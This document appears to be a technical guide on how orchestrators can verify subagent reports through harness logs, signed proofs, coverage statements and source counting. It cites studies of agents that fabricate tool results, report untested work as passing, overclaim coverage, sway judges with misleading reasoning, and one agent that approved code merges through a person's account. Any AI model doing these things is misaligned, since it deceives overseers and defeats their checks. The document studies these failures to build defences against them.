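Sun and colleagues first used the verifier to choose among five recorded runs for each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, where some runs had passed and others had failed. The verifier ranked a passing run first in 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a scoring system that used the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, to score transcripts. The best published version of that scoring system, which used a different model, ranked a passing run first in about 28.

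The advantage may be slightly smaller than it looks, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed. This can favor a system that sorts runs into a few verdicts over one that gives each run a precise score.

In another experiment, an agent could submit claims to a verifier while it worked and receive counterexamples. If the agent tried to stop before the verifier had issued a verdict, the harness sent it back, up to three times. The agent tried each task once with the verifier and once without it. It passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With the verifier, the agent also improved from 8 to 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems and from 37 to 45 of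 50 security tasks.

The verifier made these runs take about ten times as long. The agent without it did not get the same extra time, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work. Checking each recorded run took tens of minutes, although the agent had needed only about three minutes to produce one. The transcript scorer made each comparison in seconds.

In two of its six mistakes on the 36 tasks, the verifier accepted failed work because it judged the work against files the agent had produced. In one of these cases, the agent had repaired a database, and the verifier checked the result against the repaired database. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. One task named three software packages, and the verifier rejected a program that also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python. In the remaining two, it could not run the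 necessary checks, in one case because the image-recognition model they required was unavailable.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, avoided some other errors. One agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and save the fifth, but got the ranking wrong. GPT-5.6-luna accepted the saved document because it matched the ranking in the transcript. GPT-5.6-terra treated the transcript only as a record of what the agent had calculated and gave the verdict "partial". But it still accepted the repaired database and rejected the program that imported `sys`.

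## Does it matter who recorded the evidence?

It does, because a subagent can write a log of tests it never ran. How far an orchestrator can trust a log depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it afterward.

| Evidence | Who could fake it | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the report | The subagent | Some slips, because the subagent has to look again before it answers |
| Output that the harness captured | Anyone who can write to the harness's records | Copying errors and fabricated results |
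| A signed record that an outsider can check | Anyone who controls the recorder or its key | Forged or altered records from a subagent steered by text it read |

In prompt injection, a subagent follows instructions contained in a web page, file or tool result. The subagent may then be serving whoever wrote the instructions, so it may tamper with evidence that a merely careless subagent would leave alone.

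### A pasted log is the subagent's word

When a model pastes a tool's output into a report, it has to write the output out again, just as it writes the rest of the report. The recipient can't tell from the text whether the model copied the output accurately, copied it with errors or made it up, so a pasted log is self-reported evidence.

Some invented results are mistakes that the harness helps cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes models that wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The harness prioritized the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer stated the result the model expected. This explained 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call.

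Models also make things up when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) set 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned unusable output. With a typical system prompt, 14.10% of responses either stated a value the tool had not supplied or declined to answer, citing a made-up policy or limitation. Adding one sentence that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before answering reduced the rate to 0.87%.

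Self-reported evidence is therefore worth requesting, because a status line takes a few tokens and seems to prevent most of these errors. But it can't stop a subagent from writing "OK" after a failure. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent submitted "passed" evidence for features it had never tested.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls evidence soft if accepting it means trusting the agent, and hard if it doesn't. A pasted log is soft evidence even if it is accurate, while a rerun of the tests is hard evidence.

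### How a harness keeps its own record

The harness executes every tool call, so it can record the calls without the subagent's help:

1. The subagent asks to run `npm test`.
2. The harness runs the command and saves the command, output, exit code and time under an identifier, such as `run-0142`. It saves them where the subagent cannot write.
3. The harness gives the subagent the output and the identifier.
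4. The subagent cites `run-0142` in its report instead of pasting the log.
5. The orchestrator, or a program acting for it, opens the saved record and compares it with the claim.

If the subagent invents an identifier, the lookup finds nothing. If it cites a real run that failed, the orchestrator sees the failure.

NabaOS, the system in which Basu had models tag their claims, works this way. For every tool call, it creates a receipt that contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as who sent each email. If the model reports five emails and the receipt shows three, a program can flag the mismatch. Basu tested it on 1,800 responses, two thirds of which contained planted errors. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false statements that nothing was found, and 87.6% of wrong counts. The checks added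 less than 15 milliseconds per response.

NabaOS signs each receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published signature formula does not include that number. The formula does include a hash of the raw output, so a checker that still has the output can recount the results.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) shows how to add a record to an existing agent without modifying it. The prototype runs alongside Codex and uses hooks triggered at moments such as before and after a tool call. Hooks can miss some calls, so the prototype also copies the whole transcript unchanged and treats the copy as authoritative. A model then builds a graph that links each claim to the actions and files behind it.

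In one session, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, and reported one passing test run in its closing status. The record showed two runs, one covering the function's main behavior and the other covering a guard against missing nodes that the agent had added later. Kim and colleagues call the graph an audit aid because the model that draws it can make mistakes, and a reviewer can always go back to the copied transcript. They present two examples but did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph.

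A log recorded by the harness can still mislead if the tool returned incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that checks against recorded tool output catch fabrications that conflict with the output, but largely miss fabrications built on truncated data, because they match what the agent received. Even the model that fabricated least, from DeepSeek, did so in 27.2% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data.

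A record can also attribute an action to the wrong party. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. Over several weeks, the only approval for 27% of the merges (71 of 263) came from a coding agent using the technical lead's GitHub account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead. No one had altered these records, and they correctly showed which account had approved the change, but not who had made the decision. The study recommends recording the account and the decision-maker separately, and keeping agents' credentials away from the controls meant to restrain those agents.

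### Proof-Carrying Messages

A harness record is enough when the recipient can open it and trusts the software that wrote it. An agent at another company may not be able to open the record or trust the software. For such cases, *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that takes its name and general approach from proof-carrying code.

In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a certain website. An ordinary digital signature would prove that the message came from A, but not that these claims are true, because A can sign a false message with its own key.

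PCM therefore gives the keys to a signer, a separate service that the agent can call but not control. The signer can run under a different user account or on a different machine. It receives each tool call first, decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person, and records the decision. An executor, another service outside the agent, then runs the important calls and reports the results to the signer.

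The agent can also run a tool itself and report the result, but the signer marks that record as the agent's own report. The signer bases the mark on which service sent the result, so the agent cannot change it by labeling its report as the executor's. A claim supported only by the agent's own report cannot count as proven.

#### The log and its proofs

The signer adds each record to the end of a log and never edits earlier ones. The sender can show that a record is in the log without sending the whole log. Suppose the log has eight records. The signer hashes each one, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. It signs the root along with the number of records.

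To prove that record 3 is in the log, the sender supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4 (h4), the combined hash of records 1 and 2 (h12), and the combined hash of records 5 to 8 (h5678). The recipient calculates the rest:

```
hash of record 3      -> h3
hash of h3 and h4     -> h34
hash of h12 and h34   -> h1234
hash of h1234, h5678  -> root
```

If the result matches the signed root, record 3 was in the log when the signer signed it. Changing one character of the record would produce a different root. This is an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash, so a log of a million records needs 20 hashes.

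The recipient checks the signature with the signer's public key, which it must already have. It doesn't need to contact the signer or see the other records.

#### Proven, unproven and failed

The recipient's software gives each claim one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | A record written by someone other than the agent shows exactly what the claim states | The executor ran the named test command, and it exited with 0 |
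| Unproven | The claim has no evidence, has only the agent's own report, or goes further than the record | The agent ran the tests itself and reported a pass |
| Failed | The evidence doesn't verify or contradicts the claim, or the claim breaks the format's rules | The test command is `pytest; true`, which exits with 0 even when the tests fail |

The "unproven" verdict keeps an honest agent with poor evidence from looking like a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none. The software can check a message before the recipient's model sees it, then show the model which claims are proven and which rest only on the sender's word.

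PCM also limits what an agent may request. Alice's approval becomes a grant, a signed permission that covers refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If a grant allows delegation, the agent can pass part of it to another agent, but only with the same or tighter limits. A request for $500 fails however persuasive the message is, because ordinary code compares the amount with the grant.

The first version covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file with certain contents. An orchestrator could use it to confirm that the `legacyAuthorize` tests passed, but not that 17 of the 23 lines are calls. It could prove that a research subagent reached a website, but not what the page contained.

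### How many false messages got through

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false. Some cited events that never happened, while others used altered records, expired permissions or evidence from a different run. The table shows how many false messages each kind of recipient accepted.

| What the recipient checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
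|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents) | 712 |
| The PCM signer's signature on the message, but no evidence | 643 |
| The rules of one of six deployed protocols | 504 to 712 |
| The rules of three deployed protocols together | 365 |
| All of PCM's rules | 10 |

PCM's software rejected 626 of the false messages and marked another 76 as unproven. It accepted ten, although Ghosh's target had been zero. All ten rested on stale evidence. In five, a test suite had passed, but it failed after the code changed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the earlier version.

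A signature alone provides little protection, as the 643 in the second row shows. Most of the protection comes from requiring each claim to match a record that the agent did not write.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the deployed protocols than it looks. Ghosh modeled them from their specifications instead of running their software, and none of them was meant to prove all these kinds of claim. Two are for authorizing purchases, so they couldn't catch the 450 false messages about tests, websites and files. Ghosh also chose the types of false message and designed the protocol that did best against them. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than stale evidence. Ghosh fixed those problems, added messages that tested the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. False messages from another team would be a stronger test.

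The software accepted 69 of the 83 honest messages, marked 12 as unproven and wrongly rejected 2. In both rejected messages, the sender correctly claimed to have reached a website, but the site had returned "page not found", which the executor recorded as an error.

A message with one claim and its evidence was typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without proof. A message with three claims was 11.7 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 tokens, but ordinary software can check the evidence without putting it in a model's context. Checking took about one millisecond. The sender also had to wait about a second for the signer to sign a root that included its latest records.

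### What "proven" leaves open

Proof that something happened doesn't show that it is still true, so a recipient can refuse evidence that is more than a few minutes old or that predates the last change to whatever it is about to act on. Ghosh also plans to have the executor record which version of the code it tested. For code, an orchestrator can already bind the log to a commit, which would have exposed the five stale test results.

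The sender also chooses which records to include, so the recipient cannot tell whether the sender withheld others. A proof doesn't reveal the agent's intentions, because a steered agent can still request anything its grants allow and attach genuine evidence to the request.

PCM also moves trust to the signer instead of removing the need for it. The current version uses one key to sign messages, grants and the log, so anyone who stole that key could forge all three.

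### Checking a whole case or gating each step

*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) addresses part of the problem of missing evidence by checking the records of a whole case, possibly long after the agents involved have shut down. In the paper's example, a doctor opens a case, one agent orders a laboratory test, another returns the result, and a third submits an insurance claim. A fixed list of rules specifies which events the case must contain, how those events must connect, and the order in which they must occur. The program recalculates the hashes, compares the root with one saved earlier, and then applies the rules.

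The program checks each case against a list of required steps, so a case fails if the laboratory result was already missing when someone saved the records, even though every hash is correct. PCM has no such list, so its recipient would have to know what to ask for. The list helps only when the steps are known in advance, which is true of an insurance claim but seldom of open-ended research. In a small test on synthetic records, the program accepted both valid cases and rejected all 13 faulty ones. Alshammari and Bahsi assume the saved root is trustworthy, since an attacker who controlled it could replace the whole case.

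In *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent cannot mark work as reviewed, tested or done until the system has fresh evidence for the current version of the code. The system signs its receipts with a local key, and it rejected all 18 kinds of tampering the researchers tried.

In a separate experiment, they planted faults and counted how often the loop made the code worse, so that it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with a simple loop that had a similar computing budget, and in 2 with the full system. It happened 14 times with a version that included a reviewer but did not make the agent wait for its approval. The improvement therefore came largely from requiring the evidence before the agent could continue. The experiment used one family of models and 24 tasks.

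### When signatures are worth the trouble

Inside a single harness, an orchestrator usually needs a protected log more than signatures. A signature is useful only if the subagent cannot get the key. An operator who can keep a key from the subagent can usually protect the log too, and then the orchestrator can read the log directly. Most of the benefit comes from replacing pasted output with a pointer to that log.

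Signatures help inside a harness when the subagent has broad permissions or the records pass through places it can write to. *Assay* (2026) signs each line of its evidence log with a key held outside the code repository and blocks the change if any line is altered or unsigned. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), agents write proofs about software, and the prover would normally have administrator rights that would let it merge its work without passing the checks. The system confines its agents to a sandbox and gives a separate gatekeeper sole ownership of a signed log. Before allowing a merge, the gatekeeper also checks whether anyone has deleted a record. The sandbox provides most of the protection, and the signatures reveal tampering if it fails.

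Signatures are much more useful between organizations. A customer's orchestrator cannot look inside a supplier's harness, so without a signature it cannot tell that harness's records from text the supplier's agent made up. If the supplier runs the signer, the customer has to trust the supplier but no longer its agent. This protects the customer from an agent that makes things up or follows instructions on a web page, but not from a supplier that might itself lie. The two companies also need to reach an agreement before the first message. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) describes one that covers whose records to accept, in what format, under which policies and with which trusted keys.

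The consequences of a mistake matter too. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of freedom for coding agents and requires signed records only at the highest, where agents merge and release code without a person reviewing each change. One level lower, where subagents build on each other's work, it requires hashes that trace every handoff. The paper does not test these thresholds, but they are a sensible starting point. A refund may justify a signed approval even within one company, because the money leaves immediately and an auditor may ask months later who allowed it. A search for call sites does not justify one, because the orchestrator can run it again.

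## What can genuine evidence leave out?

The subagent decides which records to cite, and neither a harness log nor a signature changes that. An orchestrator can therefore check every item in a report, find nothing wrong, and still get a false picture of the work.

### Twelve real defects and 59 unopened files

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to review all 100 files of a billing service for security defects. The report lists 12 defects, each with a file path, a line number and the code in question, and all 12 are real. It ends with "I reviewed the full codebase," but the subagent opened only 41 of the files.

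Checking the 12 findings more carefully would not reveal the gap, because they all come from the 41 files the subagent opened. It might even do harm, since 12 correct findings make the closing sentence more believable.

If the unopened files have defects at the same rate, they contain about 17 more (59 × 12/41). The number would be lower if the subagent opened the riskiest files first. Defects that involve two files are a bigger problem, for example when one function assumes that another has already checked the user's permissions. The 100 files form 4,950 pairs, but the 41 opened files form only 820, so the subagent could have compared at most 17% of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents almost never reported a planted defect unless they had read every line needed to identify it.

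A subagent can be just as selective with test runs. If a test suite fails three times and passes on the fourth try, the subagent can cite the fourth run and leave out the rest. The harness can prevent this by listing every run of the same command beside the one the subagent cites.

### Coverage statements from the harness

A coverage statement that the subagent writes is one more claim to check. For the file review, the harness can calculate the statement itself, using the method that OverclaimBench uses to find untouched files. It checks every file in the delivered commit that falls within the task and attaches a list of the unopened ones to the report. The orchestrator would then see something like this:

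```
Files in scope:  100
Opened:          41
Not opened:      59 (list in logs/coverage-7.txt)
Lines shown:     6,120 of 22,400
```

The number of lines read matters because reading one line is enough to mark a file as opened. In the OverclaimBench runs that opened every file, 17.8% of agents had read less than half of the lines.

The harness also has to distinguish text the model saw from text that only a program processed. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in collections of up to 290,956. In the largest collection, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find every statement that the accompanying passage contradicted. It read a small sample, wrote rules that looked for cues such as negation and mismatched numbers, and ran them on the whole collection. A command log would correctly show that the program had processed every document, but 98.9% of them never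 appeared in the model's context. GPT-6.1 Sol found 17.7% of the contradictions, while Claude Opus 5.5, which had subagents read the documents in batches, found 79.7%.

Agents seldom report this unprompted. In 184 of 200 runs with GPT models, the final message did not mention that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 did better. In 72 of 100 runs it reported that results might be missing, and in 27 it mentioned some other limitation.

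A percentage also needs a known total. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of three conferences for each of seven years. An automatic check rejected the agent's claim to have finished when the spreadsheet had 8 of the 21 cities, and accepted it once all 21 were there. Open-ended research rarely has such a list. *Forage V2* (2026) reports that an agent collecting documents from archives claimed 100% coverage when it had found only 15.9% of them, because it assumed there were no others. For web research, the harness can list the queries and the pages opened, but an orchestrator should treat any coverage percentage as a guess.

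A complete coverage statement doesn't show that the subagent understood what it read, since OverclaimBench agents missed some defects even when all the evidence was in view.

### When nothing was found

A subagent that finds nothing has no sentence to quote as evidence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a missing item justifies the answer "no". The source must be complete and cover everything the question asks about. In the paper's example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from a complete index of the conference's titles, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

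In the study, three small models answered pairs of questions that differed only in how much the source covered. When the correct answer was "unknown", the models answered "no" 37% to 76% of the time. Explaining the rule and telling them to choose "unknown" when in doubt reduced this to 12% to 31%, but all three models then rejected more of the justified "no" answers.

In another condition, the models also had to describe what the question asked about and what the evidence covered. When they got the answer wrong, their first mistake was most often in describing the evidence. A search log can supply that description from records instead. For the claim that no code outside src/ calls `legacyAuthorize`, a hypothetical log might look like this:

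```
Command:      git grep -n -i legacyauthorize 4e1f9a2 -- . ':!src'
Result:       no matches
Control:      the same search with src/ included finds 23 lines
Not covered:  other repositories, installed packages, and code that
              assembles the function's name while running
```

The control is a search for something known to be there, so it would also come back empty if the subagent had misspelled the name. The last line limits the claim to one repository. Deleting the function could still break a program elsewhere.

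Web searches are harder to log usefully because they rarely return nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that retrieval tools return their best matches even when nothing they hold answers the query, so "a miss looks exactly like a hit". After a miss, the log might show ten results that the subagent judged irrelevant, and the orchestrator has to trust that judgment or read the results itself.

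The study tested a tool that could instead return a message saying it had found nothing reliable. After seeing this message, three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, usually declined to answer, and their made-up answers fell by 84%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Those answers may be right, but the search log doesn't support them.

An orchestrator can also decide in advance where a subagent must look. *GroundEval* (2026) grades agents this way on questions such as whether anyone wrote a postmortem after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" gets full credit only if its record shows that it checked the places where a postmortem would be. This works for a company's own systems, where someone knows what those places are.

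### Several citations with one origin

Citations can also mislead readers about how much support a claim has. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches were agency stories, articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that likely matched those in it.

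They then gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had little evidence except the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
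| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, but without the note it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. All four models are older than the ones most orchestrators now use, but the results suggest that a capable orchestrator can discount copies if someone labels them, and may not recognize reworded copies without a label.

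If 16 independent sources each estimate a number with a standard error of 8, their average has a standard error of 8/√16, or 2. If all 16 repeat one source, the standard error remains 8, and anyone who treats them as independent is four times too confident. In simulations with 16 reports, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that this overconfidence depended on the number of independent origins and disappeared only when every report had its own.

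An orchestrator should therefore count the origins of the evidence instead of the links to it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a prompt that has a model trace each citation to the original source of its support, group the citations by origin, and accept them as independent only if there are at least two groups.

Software can do part of the grouping by matching text. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one article from each group of copies. It then accepted 9% of copied lies, down from about 60%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. But the software matched none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether the later article named any new people or places, caught most of those rewrites but only 17% of the real articles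 that journalists had based on a shared source.

Subagents can create the same problem by reading the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents saw one feed. Groups accepted rumors more than half the time, both when the agents voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers. The study recommends recording which passages support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. Before treating its subagents' agreement as confirmation, an orchestrator can also compare the lists of pages they opened.

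### Conclusions that outrun their evidence

A subagent can report every observation correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed command-line tasks by one agent system. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed something wrong during its checks but blamed it on something other than its work, such as a fault in its test script.

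One remedy is to require the subagent to return evidence against its conclusion, but *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so they knew the right answer to each question and which documents supported it. In some runs, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer.

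The suggestion reduced accuracy by more than 40 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose searches also found much less opposing evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points even though its searches found opposing evidence as often as before. The suggestion barely affected Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

The researchers then told the agents to look for counter-evidence or read both sides. Some agents opened more of the opposing documents and became less accurate, while others became more accurate without opening many more of them. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, but reading opposing evidence and giving it proper weight are separate steps.

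The requirement still helps, because it gives the orchestrator something to weigh that it would not otherwise have seen. But a subagent can satisfy it with a weak objection, so the orchestrator should name the alternative when it can. For the earlier claim that a regulator fined a company $2 million, the orchestrator could ask for any evidence that the payment was a settlement.

### A second search from scratch

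An orchestrator can also give the same task to a second subagent without showing it the first report. Xiao and Yu's results are a good reason to withhold the report, since a wrong answer in the prompt can affect what an agent finds and what it concludes.

Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. Say the first subagent finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, including 8 of the same ones. The second has then found two thirds of the first one's defects. If it also found two thirds of all the defects, there are 15 in total (10 ÷ 2/3). Together the subagents have found 14 different defects, so about one remains.

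The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every defect is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Obvious defects turn up in both searches, which makes the estimate too low. If both subagents skipped the same 59 files, the estimate would apply only to the 41 they opened. If a coverage statement lists the 59 unopened files, sending the second subagent to them is more useful than having it repeat the whole review.

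Subagents that use the same search tool may make the same mistakes. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two documents on a results page, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong answer. For nine of the ten models, putting the document with the wrong answer first clearly increased how often the agent gave that answer, by 8 to 66 points. Two agents that saw the same page could easily agree on the same error, so a second search should use different queries and, if possible, a different tool.

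### Do orchestrators use the evidence they get?

Better evidence helps only if the orchestrator uses it. Much of the research on this is about agents that search alone, but an orchestrator does a similar job when it compares several reports with a list of requirements.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. For each condition, a model recorded whether the search results supported it, contradicted it or left it open, and whether the agent believed that the answer met it. The researchers use the term illusory completion for cases where an agent treats the question as settled while a condition is unsupported or contradicted. They describe four ways this happens:

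- The agent asserts that the answer meets a condition without any evidence.
- It overlooks evidence that the answer fails a condition.
- It repeats unproductive searches and then gives up.
- It stops without ever considering one of the conditions.

Even the most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave such an answer to 52% of the questions. It answered 57% correctly, but about a third of those answers lacked support for at least one condition. An orchestrator that judged the agent only by whether its answers were correct would miss this lack of support.

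Ko and colleagues then showed agents an updated list of which conditions had support after every step. With the larger of two open models, incomplete answers fell from 76% to 50% and accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Making the same agent search longer without the list reduced incomplete answers almost as much, to 53%, but raised accuracy by only two points. The list seems to have helped mainly by moving the agent away from wrong candidates. It did little for Tongyi DeepResearch (52% to 51%), and when smaller models tracked the conditions, unsupported assertions became more common. An orchestrator could similarly list its requirements in advance and mark which ones have support as reports arrive.

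Agents may also fail to act on a decisive passage. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), giving agents the passage that settled the question raised accuracy by 26 points for the model Nemotron and 57 points for Qwen3.5. Nemotron still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, compared with 89% when it got the same passages outside a live search. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit, although the answer was already in its context.

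Orchestrators can also discard the labels on evidence. In the contradiction task from *MExAS*, Opus 5.5 had its subagents mark each document as a contradiction, irrelevant or uncertain, and they marked 5,161 as uncertain. Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of these, then added all 5,161 to its answer without noting the uncertainty. Only 55% of the documents it returned were correct.

An orchestrator may also give more weight to who sent a report than to the evidence. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators with four subagents, one of which gave risky advice. On average, orchestrators acted on the risky advice in 72% of cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it. That figure alone does not show that identity was the reason, but changing the model name or family displayed for a subagent also changed how often orchestrators followed it.

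Hiding these labels was the most consistently helpful of three defenses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three harnesses tested, so verifying an identity doesn't replace checking the claim. Orchestrators were more likely to abandon the risky advice when the correction came from a different model family than from their own, which is another reason to use a different model for a second search.

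Wording can mislead a model that checks the work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning that agents gave for their actions but left the actions and their results unchanged. Judge models then accepted many more failed runs as successful, especially when the new text described progress that had not happened. Warning the judges or giving them more time to reason reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

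An orchestrator could show its judge only the claim and the evidence, without the subagent's explanation. A similar change in the study, removing the agents' reasoning, led most judges to miss more of the successful runs, probably because the actions were hard to interpret without it. Stating the method beside each piece of evidence might prevent some of these errors, but the study did not test this.

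## What does evidence cost in tokens and context?

Evidence costs little if the subagent sends only pointers to it, and a great deal if the orchestrator reads whole transcripts. In the worked example below, attaching full evidence to 160 claims adds about 65 cents, while attaching pointers adds about 6 cents. Space in the orchestrator's context is usually a tighter limit than money. No published study appears to have measured the cost of evidence separately from the cost of running several agents.

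### Where the costs arise

Evidence adds to the cost of a report in four ways:

1. The subagent has to write it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output at five times the price of input for every Claude model.
2. The orchestrator has to read it, which also uses up part of its context window.
3. The orchestrator reads it again on every later turn. A model remembers nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains.
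4. The orchestrator has to wait while the subagent writes the evidence and while someone checks it.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) notes that when an agent receives its full history on every turn, the total number of tokens it reads grows quadratically with the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the agent has read 55,000 tokens after ten turns and 210,000 after twenty.

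### One report in four designs

Suppose a subagent returns 20 claims of 30 tokens each. Each claim has either 150 tokens of evidence (a short paragraph) or a 15-token pointer, and the subagent's transcript is 50,000 tokens long. These numbers are illustrative.

| Design | Calculation | Tokens the orchestrator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bare summary | 20 × 30 | 600 |
| Pointers to stored files, none opened | 20 × (30 + 15) | 900 |
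| Pointers to stored files, five opened | 900 + 5 × 150 | 1,650 |
| Evidence inside the report | 20 × (30 + 150) | 3,600 |
| Full transcript | | 50,000 |

The orchestrator would read more with pointers than with the evidence in the report only if it opened more than 18 of the 20 pointers.

According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its work but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. All 20 claims fit within that range with pointers to their evidence, but only 11 fit into 2,000 tokens if the report includes the evidence itself. That evidence has to be passages rather than whole pages, because Anthropic puts the average web page at about 2,500 tokens, and 20 pages would take up as much space as the transcript.

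In an appendix to its 2025 post on the Research system, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their output to files, particularly structured output such as code and reports. This saves context and keeps details from getting lost as agents retell each other's work. The slides in *Sequential subagents* list source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first details lost in a retelling, and an orchestrator needs all three to check a claim.

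### Eight reports and ten later turns

Suppose eight subagents each return such a report, and the orchestrator takes ten more turns after first reading them. The costs below use Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, which are $20 per million output tokens and $4 per million ordinary input tokens. With caching, input costs $5 per million tokens on the first reading and $0.20 on each later one.

| Design | Tokens the subagents write | Tokens added to the orchestrator's context | Tokens re-read over ten turns | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
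|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare summary | 4,800 | 4,800 | 48,000 | $0.31 | $0.13 |
| Pointers, none opened | 7,200 | 7,200 | 72,000 | $0.46 | $0.19 |
| Pointers, five opened per report | 7,200 | 13,200 | 132,000 | $0.72 | $0.24 |
| Evidence inside the report | 28,800 | 28,800 | 288,000 | $1.84 | $0.78 |
| Full transcript | 4,800 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 | $17.70 | $2.90 |

The transcript row counts only the closing summaries as writing, because the harness can copy the rest. With caching, including evidence in the reports costs about 0.4 cents more per claim than a bare summary, and including a pointer that is never opened costs about 0.04 cents more.

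The table leaves out the calls that open the pointers. Each extra turn makes the orchestrator re-read everything in its context. For a context of 100,000 tokens, that costs 2 cents with caching and 40 cents without it. An orchestrator that needs several pieces of evidence should therefore request them in one turn.

### What prompt caching changes

A prompt cache saves the results of processing a prompt so that the model can reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price to reuse it. If reuse costs a tenth, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of 10 times.

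Caching changes which cost is largest. When the reports include the evidence, re-reading them costs $1.15 of the $1.84 total without caching, but only $0.06 of $0.78 with it. Writing the reports costs $0.58 either way, including $0.48 for the evidence. An operator with caching therefore saves more by having subagents write less than by reducing what the orchestrator re-reads. However, caching doesn't free any space in the context window.

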